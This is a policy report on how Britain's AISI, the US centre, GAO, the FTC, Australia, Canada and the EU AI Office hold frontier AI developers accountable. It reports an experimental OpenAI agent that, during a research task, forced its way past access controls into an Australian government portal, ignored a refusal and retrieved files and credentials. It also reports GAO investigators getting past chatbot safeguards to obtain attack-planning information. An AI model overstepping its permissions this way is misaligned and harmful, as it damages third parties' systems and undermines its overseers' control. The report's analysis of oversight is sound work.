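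The security argument justifies letting the US government go first, but not necessarily keeping AISI out until launch. If the American review took the full 30 days in the June executive order and the company then released the model immediately, AISI would have no time for its own tests, the most thorough of which take several weeks. A rule making AISI wait could therefore end British pre-release testing, unless the two governments tested at the same time or the company delayed its launch.

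### What allies stand to lose

Chatham House argued that excluding allied safety institutes would leave the United States no better prepared for a crisis such as an AI-related financial crash. Governments would enter such a crisis with less evidence about the models and less experience of working together. AISI similarly said in its response to the September request that the risks "do not stop at national borders".

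A purely American review might also be less thorough. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said AISI had more capacity than its American counterpart. The US centre, which has a much smaller budget, also lacks a permanent head, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. Leaving AISI out for long makes little sense if the aim is to find dangerous flaws before release.

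Secrecy is a further problem. RUSI accepted that governments can have legitimate reasons to see a model early, but objected that outsiders could not examine the classified threshold in the executive order. In September, organisations on the American left and right asked the Trump administration to publish its AI security framework, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). While the framework remained unpublished, Britain could not easily predict when AISI would lose access or argue that Washington had broken its own rules.

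RUSI also warned that sudden restrictions would encourage other countries to build their own models or adopt those with published weights, many of which are Chinese. That would work against one aim of the policy, which was to protect America's lead. Narayan said in his October speech that Britain would develop more of its own AI infrastructure, although this would not quickly give it a substitute for the leading American models.

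### Whether a British law would have helped

After the Mythos 5.1 report, Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute relying on volunteers had "no teeth" and that governments should make testing compulsory. A British law would probably have affected the September request most and the June order least.

In June, Anthropic would have faced American criminal penalties for giving the models to AISI without a licence. Britain could have fined the company for refusing, but could not have protected it from prosecution in the United States. Britain also could not have threatened to block sales, because Anthropic had already switched off both models worldwide. The EU's law lets its AI Office demand access to models, yet the EU lost Mythos in June. The comparison is only partial, because Anthropic had offered access by agreement and the EU had not used its legal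 power to demand it.

A British law making testing a condition of sale would not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was supplying the model only to American organisations. Parliament could have imposed a broader duty on any developer that did business in Britain, whether or not it sold the model there. Anthropic might have complied, since it has an office in London and no American order is known to have prevented it from doing so. But such a law would have gone further than most product rules, and the US government would probably have objected.

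The September request is the strongest case for legislation. Under such a law, OpenAI and Anthropic could have told the White House that they had to submit their models to AISI before selling them in Britain. No known American law required them to refuse AISI. They would still have had to choose between disappointing the White House and delaying their British launches, and some developers might well have chosen the delay.

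A British law would have made White House interference harder, but not impossible. The White House could have responded by turning its request into an order, but it would have had to find a legal basis and put the demand in writing, and a company or customer could have challenged it in court, as Anthropic's customer did in June. The law could also have required developers to tell ministers when they withheld a model and why, which might have settled who kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI.

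Britain would still need an understanding with Washington. Lutnick's letter of 26 June exempted selected partners from an export restriction, so a standing exemption for AISI seems possible in principle, but neither government has announced one. In October, Narayan was reported to be planning amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would make operators of critical infrastructure report AI-related security breaches. The amendments could help Britain respond to attacks, but they would not give AISI a right to test the models.

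### The four questions

1. Did the institute get the model? It tested Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra before release, but not Mythos 5.1. By October it had Gemini 4 Argon, and OpenAI says it later tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release.
2. Could it publish what it found? There is no public evidence that Washington stopped AISI from publishing results, but it could not report on a model it never received.
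3. Did the company change anything because of it? No change is known to have followed from AISI's exclusion. Anthropic tightened its safeguards in June under pressure from the US government.
4. Did refusal or inaction cost the company anything? Anthropic paid no known penalty in Britain for withholding Mythos 5.1. Defying the US order in June could have led to civil and criminal penalties.

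## The American centre: testing companies at home without regulatory power

Like the UK's AISI, the US centre has no legal power over developers, but most of the developers are in its own country. American courts, regulators and government buyers can reach OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI directly, and no foreign government can easily cut off the centre's access to a model. Yet on the public record the centre has achieved less than AISI with the same companies. Money and politics explain part of the gap, but the comparison suggests that distance is not the main obstacle to holding developers accountable.

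### Agreements with five developers

In August 2024 the centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. It tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 jointly with AISI that autumn, and the two institutes published the results.

Testing continued after the centre became CAISI in June 2025. Later that year, OpenAI wrote that the centre's staff had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. An attacker who combined them could have taken control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. The centre's advice was useful, but the repair was quick and OpenAI had good reason to make it.

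On 5 May 2026 the department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would also hand over new models before release, according to ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The centre had therefore reached an agreement with xAI, which is missing from AISI's published lists of partners. Within a week the announcement had disappeared from the department's website. Unnamed people cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* said White House officials had told the centre to remove it while they finished an executive order on AI. Nobody has reported that the agreements ended.

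It is harder to find out what the centre learned from this access. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, credited the centre with some of the strongest technical staff in Washington. But it noted that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by the US centre. The centre may have reported faults in confidence, so this doesn't prove that it missed them. AISI also has more than three times as many staff.

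The centre also had little say when the US government did put pressure on a developer. It appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June export order took the model offline. But Transformer reported that the decision resulted from a struggle for influence among the president's advisers, and that the centre's evaluations made little difference. The Commerce Department, the centre's parent department, issued the order but had no obligation to consider the centre's findings or act on them.

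### No director and no published assessments

In April 2026 the White House forced out the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and some officials thought he was forced out because of the administration's feud with the company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months.

In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government implemented Trump's executive order. Hindustan Times reported that the centre continued to test models internally. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. OpenAI sided with the centre and discussed with officials how to preserve its power.

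The centre became CAISSI in the autumn, with "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, in its full name. In November an Associated Press article, published by La Nación as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, reported that the centre had $10 million a year and no permanent director. The head of its parent institute was running both organisations. The centre's assessments were still not public, although members of Congress had been asking why since August.

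Staff had also recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two unnamed former officials cited in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Their account fits CNA's earlier *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which reported that in October the administration was planning to have three senior CAISSI officials report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser.

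### Independence and influence

Critics fear that the White House will use the new arrangement to change or suppress the centre's findings, for political reasons or to please the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, saw a wider shift towards treating model safety as a national security matter to be decided in secret. He told the Associated Press that such decisions "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye". The removal of Burns and the halt to publication support the critics' fear, but there is no public evidence that anyone at the White House has altered a test result.

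Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move. This is plausible, because the centre's tests had little influence in June, when presidential advisers were making the decisions. At a congressional hearing in July, Kratsios also said the centre could "certainly benefit" from more resources, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

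A bill in the House of Representatives would write the centre into law, making it harder for a president to abolish, and double its budget to $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought the centre would eventually need closer to $100 million.

The centre could stay independent even as it moves closer to the White House. AISI belongs to the office that serves Britain's prime minister, and it still publishes critical findings about named models. The halt to publication seems more serious than the change in reporting lines, because the centre can't fine companies and now can't embarrass them in public either. The centre's private advice may have more effect than before if the White House listens, but outsiders won't be able to tell whether the government acted on a warning.

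### The voluntary testing framework

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 gave several agencies 60 days to write a framework for testing frontier models. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency led the work. The centre's parent institute, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, had only a consulting role, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*.

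The order set out the main steps:

1. A developer offers a model for evaluation.
2. The government measures the model's hacking ability against a classified benchmark and decides whether it counts as a "covered frontier model".
3. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose together which partners will get early access.

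The order did not say how to choose the partners. It prohibited using the framework to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (quoted in Prairie Public, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026). The government therefore gained no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

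David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, welcomed the cut in the review period from 90 days to 30 because developers could fit the review around their other preparations without delaying a release. He also said the framework should apply only to models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). Under that limit, a developer could release a model that was much better at helping with biological weapons, but no better at hacking, without a review under the framework.

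The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. The White House would not reveal the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). By September the White House had still published none of it, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

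### Thirty withheld records

In August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against abuses of presidential power, requested the framework, the names of the companies involved and the legal basis for the reviews under the Freedom of Information Act. It sued four parts of the government on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) argued on the group's behalf that officials were now choosing which companies could release their products and which customers could have them. A White House spokesperson replied that the government was not "going to broadcast them to everyone" just because some details were unclassified, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*.

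The two sides reached an agreement about the request in September, but the administration declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October, the administration said that all 30 records it had found (60 pages) were exempt from disclosure. Protect Democracy posted the government's letter and a list of the records, which Bot Mutiny, a small website, summarised in *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

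| Records | Length | Dates in 2026 | Main reasons for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework itself | 7 pages | 31 July | National security, cybersecurity law, confidential advice |
| Draft executive order, which discusses legal authority | 7 pages | 24 May | Confidential advice to the president and from lawyers |
| 28 messages telling developers which partners could have early access | 46 pages | 25 June to 17 September | National security, cybersecurity law, business secrets |

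The messages to developers described partners whom the government had "cleared" for early access to a model. The earliest message was dated more than a month before the framework, so officials were vetting partners before they had finished writing the rules. This supports the claim that officials have influenced who gets a model first, but it doesn't prove Allen's broader claim that the government decides which companies can release a model.

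Some secrecy is reasonable. A hostile government could learn from the benchmark what American officials consider dangerous, and a list of a developer's customers could help its competitors. But Bot Mutiny noted that the letter omits what the framework requires, which developers take part and which models it covers. Without these details, people outside the government and the companies cannot tell whether a developer has kept to the framework. They also cannot easily judge whether the White House followed its own rules when, according to unnamed officials, it asked developers to withhold new models from Britain.

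### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with Trump on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to strengthen their internal controls, use an external auditor and set up a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

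Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord. In October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, which he said was meant to keep the United States dominant in AI. Clayton may also oversee the accord. But La Nación reported that by 8 November the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies.

The outside auditors could provide some scrutiny, particularly if they publish their findings. But the Associated Press noted that developers can limit independent evaluators' access or stop using them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights organisation, asked what role was left for government testing if companies were also setting up their own evaluations and hiring outsiders. The accord shares a weakness with the promises companies made to the White House in 2023, in that nobody has a public duty to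 check whether companies comply.

### What GAO could test without permission

By contrast, staff at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 without telling the developers. They used paid accounts, so they tested the products customers could buy.

GAO chose the four products because they were widely used. It randomly assigned two to a mass-casualty attack scenario and two to an electrical grid attack scenario. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that each product provided, in less than 12 hours, information that could help someone carry out an attack. The investigators triggered every product's safeguards but got past them with common techniques. They then checked the information through research, site visits and interviews with experts. GAO withheld the prompts and did not reveal which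 product had produced which plan.

GAO described the plans as largely viable. But according to MeriTalk, the agency agreed with Anthropic that it had tested the products at only one point in time, had run too few trials for statistical significance and could not compare the products. Investigators had also used outside sources and their own experience to put the plans together.

IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reported that the plans contained mistakes, including inaccurate maps, and that GAO did not test every instruction. Anthropic raised the good objection that GAO also did not measure how much time the products saved compared with an ordinary internet search. The tests show that a determined user could get past the safeguards on four popular products, but not how much more dangerous the products made that user.

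FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that one developer objected after reviewing more than 300 of GAO's prompts to its product, saying about a third had led to harmless answers, a third to refusals and a third to safer alternatives. GAO's Kevin Walsh replied that investigators had still obtained the dangerous information. Both points matter, because a safeguard that usually works can stop a casual user but still fail against someone who keeps trying.

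All four developers said they had improved their products since the tests. OpenAI reran the requests on GPT-6 Astra and reported more refusals, but nobody independent checked this. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* says that Anthropic asked GAO for more detail so that it could reproduce the results. No company is known to have fixed a particular fault because of GAO's report. Because the tests were kept secret, developers also couldn't start repairs while testing was under way.

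GAO cannot punish a developer, and it made no recommendations in this report. But it answers to Congress, which can hold hearings and pass laws. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the tests, will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2027. She plans to hold one of her first hearings on AI risks, according to WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*. This arrangement is close to what Bovens called diagonal accountability, though so far Hassan has only promised a hearing.

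A foreign institute could copy much of GAO's method. AISI or an Australian auditor needs only an account to test a product on public sale, and a developer that dislikes the results can't easily keep testers out without also inconveniencing customers. But it can close accounts it recognises as belonging to testers, and one company suspended an investigator's account after GAO's tests ended. Covert testers also can't examine a model with its safeguards switched off unless the developer sells or publishes such a version.

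### What the FTC can demand

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects American consumers and competition. At the end of September 2026, one of its officials confirmed that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

The FTC Act already prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, so Congress did not need to pass a separate law to prohibit them in AI. A developer that falsely told customers it had tested a safeguard could be in breach of the Act, just as a company that lied about a car's brakes could be. The FTC might also argue that selling a product with a serious, avoidable danger was unfair, though that would be harder to prove.

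The FTC can order companies to produce documents and answer questions, and can ask a court to enforce its demands. In September 2025 it ordered OpenAI, Meta, xAI and four other companies to explain how they tested AI chatbots for harm to children. Similar demands in the current inquiry could uncover internal test results, staff warnings and the reasons for a release. The US centre sees such material only if a developer chooses to share it, and GAO could not have obtained it by using a customer's account.

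If the FTC finds a violation, it can seek an order that changes the company's conduct. It usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, but breaking the order can lead to large fines. Investigations often take years, and many end without a case. The FTC has no general power to approve a model before release, and a developer that honestly describes a dangerous model may not have deceived anyone.

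| | US centre | GAO | FTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs the developer's permission? | Yes | No, once the product is on sale | No |
| Can it examine a model before release? | Yes, under an agreement | No, unless it gets access another way | It can demand documents, but does not routinely test models |
| Can it see internal test results? | If the developer shares them | Not through covert tests | Yes, if they are relevant to an inquiry |
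| Does it report publicly? | It has published no assessments since June 2026 | Yes, though it hid which product gave which result | Usually only after an inquiry has advanced |
| Can it attach a consequence? | No | Only indirectly, through Congress | Yes, through orders and the courts |

Before a release, the American government therefore depends on a centre that can test a model but cannot require the developer to fix it. After a release, GAO can test the product without permission and the FTC can punish some kinds of misconduct, but by then a dangerous model may already be in use. A developer that expected an investigation might still be more careful before release, but only if the FTC were willing to act and the company's conduct would break an existing law.

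### The four questions

1. Did the institute get the model? Yes, from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to provide models in May 2026, but there is no public list of what the centre received.
2. Could it publish what it found? It could until June 2026, when officials told it to stop. GAO published its results without linking them to particular products.
3. Did the company change anything because of it? OpenAI said it fixed two flaws that the centre found in 2025. All four developers said they had improved their products since GAO's tests, but did not trace a particular repair to its findings.
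4. Did refusal or inaction cost the company anything? No known penalty followed from ignoring the centre. Anthropic suffered under the June export order, but the centre's tests had little influence on that decision. The FTC inquiry could eventually bring a legal cost.

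## What Australia and Canada could demand of OpenAI after incidents at home

In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke into an Australian government website. Unlike GAO and the FTC, Australia had no product to test and no suspicion to follow up. Its AI safety institute had only begun work that year, and the government learned of the break-in nearly three months later, because OpenAI told it. Ministers and MPs then got an apology, a promise of faster warnings and the chance to question a senior executive, apparently without using any legal power over the company.

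### A search for skin medicine statistics

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance system. Services Australia, the agency that runs it, also ran a separate portal with Medicare statistics for researchers.

IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked the model, as part of its training, to research how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. OpenAI meant the model to use published figures, but the model had trouble finding them. It tried and failed to get past access controls at another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare portal on 18 June in the United States, early on 19 June in Australia.

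The model found a way to make the server there carry out instructions without an account or password. It read internal files and wrote a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

Pre-release testing would probably not have prevented this incident. OpenAI used the model only inside the company and did not intend to release it, so an institute that received every OpenAI model a month before launch might never have seen this one. OpenAI also ran the model without the full safeguards of its public products.

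### How the news reached Canberra

On 23 November the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, gave Parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs most of this timeline from them.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18–19 June | The model broke into the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security staff had recorded the incident internally |
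| 10 September | OpenAI emailed a Services Australia inbox meant for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff saw the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | Staff confirmed the flaw, told the Australian Signals Directorate (the digital intelligence agency) and took the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learned of the breach |
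| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it |

OpenAI found the break-in only because the Hugging Face attack in July had prompted it to review its earlier training runs. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed that Australia might never have discovered the break-in without the company's email.

The news reached the prime minister's office 38 days after OpenAI recorded the incident internally. OpenAI was responsible for 29 days of that delay and the Australian government for nine. OpenAI could have shortened both parts by calling a minister or the Signals Directorate, but Services Australia also rated the incident's impact "low" and was slow to pass the news on.

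Australian officials also relied heavily on OpenAI's description of the incident. In an email on 10 September, the company said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials (passwords or similar keys). Officials repeated this in a ministerial briefing on 18 September. Ten days later, according to IT-Online, OpenAI publicly listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in the meantime, but the minister's briefing was apparently wrong on an important point.

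### The institute's part

In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, the ministers Tim Ayres and Andrew Charlton said they created the institute to evaluate new AI capabilities, share information and "support timely actions" against risks. By July 2026 Charlton described it as fully operational, according to *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026), a page by the independent MP Kate Chaney.

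The institute had no visible part in the first nine days of the response. On 19 September one of Gallagher's staff texted Garrett McDonald, head of information security at Services Australia, to ask whether he had involved the institute. He had not, because his team had been busy checking the flaw and securing the system. The staffer suggested briefing the institute on Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised". The institute's general manager, Kate Conroy, contacted McDonald soon after.

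McDonald's priorities were reasonable, since a compromised server is a job for security engineers and the Signals Directorate. But the institute could have asked, for example, why the model ignored a refusal and whether OpenAI's other models did the same, which nobody could learn from a server log. The legal academic Henry Fraser had complained in July that nobody knew who would bring the government's AI safety plans together. Two months later, whether the institute was involved seems to have depended on a staffer remembering it.

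The institute later helped the prime minister's department, the Signals Directorate and other bodies carry out a "rapid review", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). There is no public evidence that the institute tested the model responsible, published its own findings or persuaded OpenAI to change anything.

### The limits of existing law

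Under Australia's federal Criminal Code, unauthorised access to restricted data is a crime only if the offender intends the access and knows it is unauthorised. This test is difficult to apply when software chose the method and its developer says it never approved that method. ABC, the public broadcaster, reported that OpenAI had probably committed no offence under current law, according to Qubit's *Ausztrália AI-hatóságot állít fel* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The Associated Press called the question unclear.

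No court is likely to settle soon whether OpenAI broke the law. The Australian Federal Police said in November that they had received no formal report of a crime and had opened no investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The victim was a government agency, so the government could presumably have made that report itself. Albanese did not answer directly when a journalist asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

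Australia's privacy law offered little more. The Privacy Act makes organisations report breaches of personal information that are likely to cause serious harm, but the model seems to have taken only aggregate statistics and technical files. Even if it had taken patient records, the duty to report would have fallen mainly on Services Australia, which held them. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to Parliament that they could choose whether to tell a victim, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

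Australian parliamentary committees can generally summon witnesses and demand documents, but they can't enforce a summons against someone in California.

### Kwon's appearance in Sydney

A committee of 12 MPs and senators was already holding an inquiry into AI, and OpenAI agreed to appear before it on 6 October. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to attend and sent Kwon, who flew in from the United States, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). There is no sign that the committee tried to summon Altman.

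Kwon opened with an apology and conceded that OpenAI's response was "not good enough". He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first. When asked why it had not called ministers, he said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*.

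The hearing revealed that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that the company was reviewing about 50 petabytes of records at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. Nobody outside OpenAI has publicly checked how thorough the review is. Anthropic's head of safeguards told the hearing by video that his company had searched for similar break-ins to Australian government systems and found none, which Australia also had no easy way to verify.

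This comes closer to Bovens's idea of accountability than most of what AISI has obtained. OpenAI had to explain itself in public to elected politicians, who asked follow-up questions. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the breach "utterly unacceptable". But the company chose its witness, and the only immediate consequence was embarrassment.

### What moved OpenAI

By 28 September OpenAI had blocked live internet access in the research environments where the breach happened and given its models stored copies of web pages instead. It had also added monitoring to alert staff to similar behaviour, and paused training and testing that let its most capable models use tools. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI presented its changes as part of an effort to rebuild trust with Australians. But it was also dealing with the Hugging Face attack and newer escapes by its agents,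 so little of the technical repair work can be credited to Australian pressure.

The change in how OpenAI reports incidents is easier to connect to Australia. Albanese told Altman that the company had taken too long and publicly criticised the delay. OpenAI apologised four days after his announcement and eight days before the hearing. Kwon then promised that the company would notify victims immediately, even with incomplete information. He said it had already told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. Better monitoring helped, and one quick report doesn't prove a lasting change, but 48 hours was a large improvement on 29 days.

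Ministers and publicity seem to have influenced OpenAI most. The hearing put OpenAI's promises on the record and may have encouraged the company to apologise beforehand. The police played no visible part. The prospect of a law may have helped, since Albanese had promised national AI standards in July, before his government knew of the breach. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the committee that they would welcome compulsory reporting. This was a small concession for OpenAI, which had already promised prompt reports, and Kwon said clear rules would have helped.

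The government nearly gave up some control over when the breach became public. On 18 September a member of Gallagher's staff worried that OpenAI might announce it before the government was ready. McDonald replied that he would ask the company to publish nothing without "mutual agreement". A government may have good security reasons for a short silence, but an open-ended agreement would have let OpenAI delay the announcement that put the company under pressure.

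### The investment OpenAI had promised

Australia also wanted OpenAI's business. On 2 December 2025 the government released a national AI plan and paused work on ten mandatory "guardrails" for AI. Johnson (2025) writes in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan* that this gave business what it wanted. On 4 December, OpenAI (2025) announced its OpenAI for Australia programme.

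The programme's main project was a large data centre in western Sydney, which OpenAI would plan with the Australian company NEXTDC and use as an early customer. OpenAI also promised credits for start-ups, and AI training for more than 1.2 million workers and small businesses through two retail groups and a bank. The data-centre agreement was a memorandum between the two companies, so ministers had no contract of their own to cancel when the breach came to light. No public evidence links the programme to the decision on the guardrails, though the timing fits Lindblom's argument that governments soften rules to attract investment.

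OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee that Australia would need to change its copyright law to attract data centres and AI training. Some in the governing Labor Party had wanted to offer AI companies legal exemptions, according to Inside Story. But by November the government had refused to exempt the two companies and told them to negotiate licences with Australian rights holders.

Australia's security agencies gave another reason to want the investment, arguing that if developers trained models in Australia, the government would gain "access and influence" over them. Australian courts and inspectors could reach a data centre in Sydney. But a government that has worked hard to attract a data centre may be slow to penalise the centre's main customer, and that company could still do its riskiest research elsewhere.

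### The plan for a regulator

On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of the rapid review and announced an AI safety regulator. The regulator could penalise developers that breach safety duties, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly. The rules would apply to every frontier developer operating in Australia at all stages of a model's development, so they could in principle cover an internal model like the one that broke into Medicare. Britain's planned reporting duty, by contrast, would fall on operators of critical infrastructure.

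The AI Safety Institute would do the independent assessments and the regulator would impose the penalties. This would address the main weakness of Australia's institute, because developers would risk punishment if they ignored a request for a model. The institute's testers could also concentrate on technical work. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find enough skilled people. The institute's small budget makes this a fair question.

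The breach seems to have changed the plans the government already had for AI safety. In July, Charlton still wanted existing agencies and regulators to handle it, and the government chose a dedicated regulator only after the review. The review recommended that the government "consider" compulsory reporting, and Albanese then promised it. The review also suggested a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm, but the government has so far agreed only to look at options for one.

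Qubit reported that David Shoebridge, a Greens senator, accused the government of giving in to the technology industry by merely considering its strictest measures. The AI researcher Toby Walsh argued that fines would not deter such rich companies and that executives should face criminal liability. The opposition coalition supported the announcement, which makes a law more likely. The government planned to introduce the bill in 2027 and had not published the penalties. It also kept the review's full report secret, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. OpenAI had not paid any known penalty for the breach.

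### Canada after Tumbler Ridge

After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that it had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous June over violent content. It had not told the police at the time because it judged that the case fell below its threshold for reporting. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called company representatives to Ottawa to explain, and OpenAI promised to refer more such cases to the police.

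As in Australia, OpenAI made its promise after pressure from ministers and the public. A safety institute would have struggled to prevent the failure by testing ChatGPT, because the problem was a decision by OpenAI's staff about one user. It could have reviewed the company's rules for contacting the police only if OpenAI had shared them.

Ministers in both countries had leverage because something had already gone wrong and voters were angry. Safety institutes are supposed to find dangers earlier, before anyone is harmed and when few people are paying attention. Australia was lucky that its warning came from a break-in that exposed mainly statistics.

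### The four questions

1. Did the institute get the model? There is no public evidence that Australia's institute examined the model that broke into the portal, which OpenAI never intended to release.
2. Could it publish what it found? It has published no known findings on the breach. The government released the review's recommendations but kept the full report secret.
3. Did the company change anything because of it? No known change followed from the institute's work. OpenAI promised faster incident reports after criticism from Australian ministers, and more referrals to the police after pressure in Canada.
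4. Did refusal or inaction cost the company anything? In Australia, the late warning brought OpenAI bad publicity and a public apology, but no known fine or prosecution. It also strengthened the case for a regulator that could impose penalties in future.

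## The European AI Office: what binding powers add

The European Union already has a regulator like the one Australia plans to create. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models with fines. A developer that refuses to let the office test a model on the EU market can break the law even if it is based in San Francisco. By early December, however, the Commission was known to have used these powers only to ask questions. The EU had also received Anthropic's Mythos models months later than AISI, which has no legal power over the company.

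### How the law reaches a company abroad

Article 2 applies the AI Act to foreign companies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market. Article 3 defines this as first supplying the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of business, whether or not customers pay. An American developer therefore can't avoid the law by giving its model away or running it on computers in the United States. Both articles appear in AGORA's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), an unofficial copy of the original Act.

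Article 54 requires a developer from outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU before it places a model on the market there. The representative keeps a copy of the model's technical documents and must cooperate with the AI Office. If it believes the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. This gives officials someone in Europe to deal with, but the article on fines applies to the developer, so the Commission can't simply collect a fine from the representative.

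The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the danger of large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. AISI has no comparable right to be told that a company is developing a powerful model.

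Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic news report. These duties still apply if a developer publishes a model's weights. They took effect in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Models already on the market at that point have a longer transition period.

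The Commission can enforce the duties in several ways.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | It must explain why it wants them and set a deadline |
| 92 | Test a model itself or appoint independent experts | The company's information is insufficient, or there is a systemic risk to investigate |
| 93 | Require a developer to comply with certain duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The measure must be necessary and appropriate |
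| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer acted intentionally or negligently |

The European Commission's *Article 93* calls corrective measures "requests", but unlike the White House's request to OpenAI and Anthropic in September, these carry a legal penalty. Under *Article 101*, a company can be fined for ignoring one, refusing access to a model or giving misleading information.

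The Commission can also demand much deeper access than developers usually volunteer. Under the procedure in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can ask for a model's weights, its source code and the same access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers did. AISI has asked companies for a similar guarantee about logging, but it can't fine a company that refuses.

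### What happens if a developer refuses

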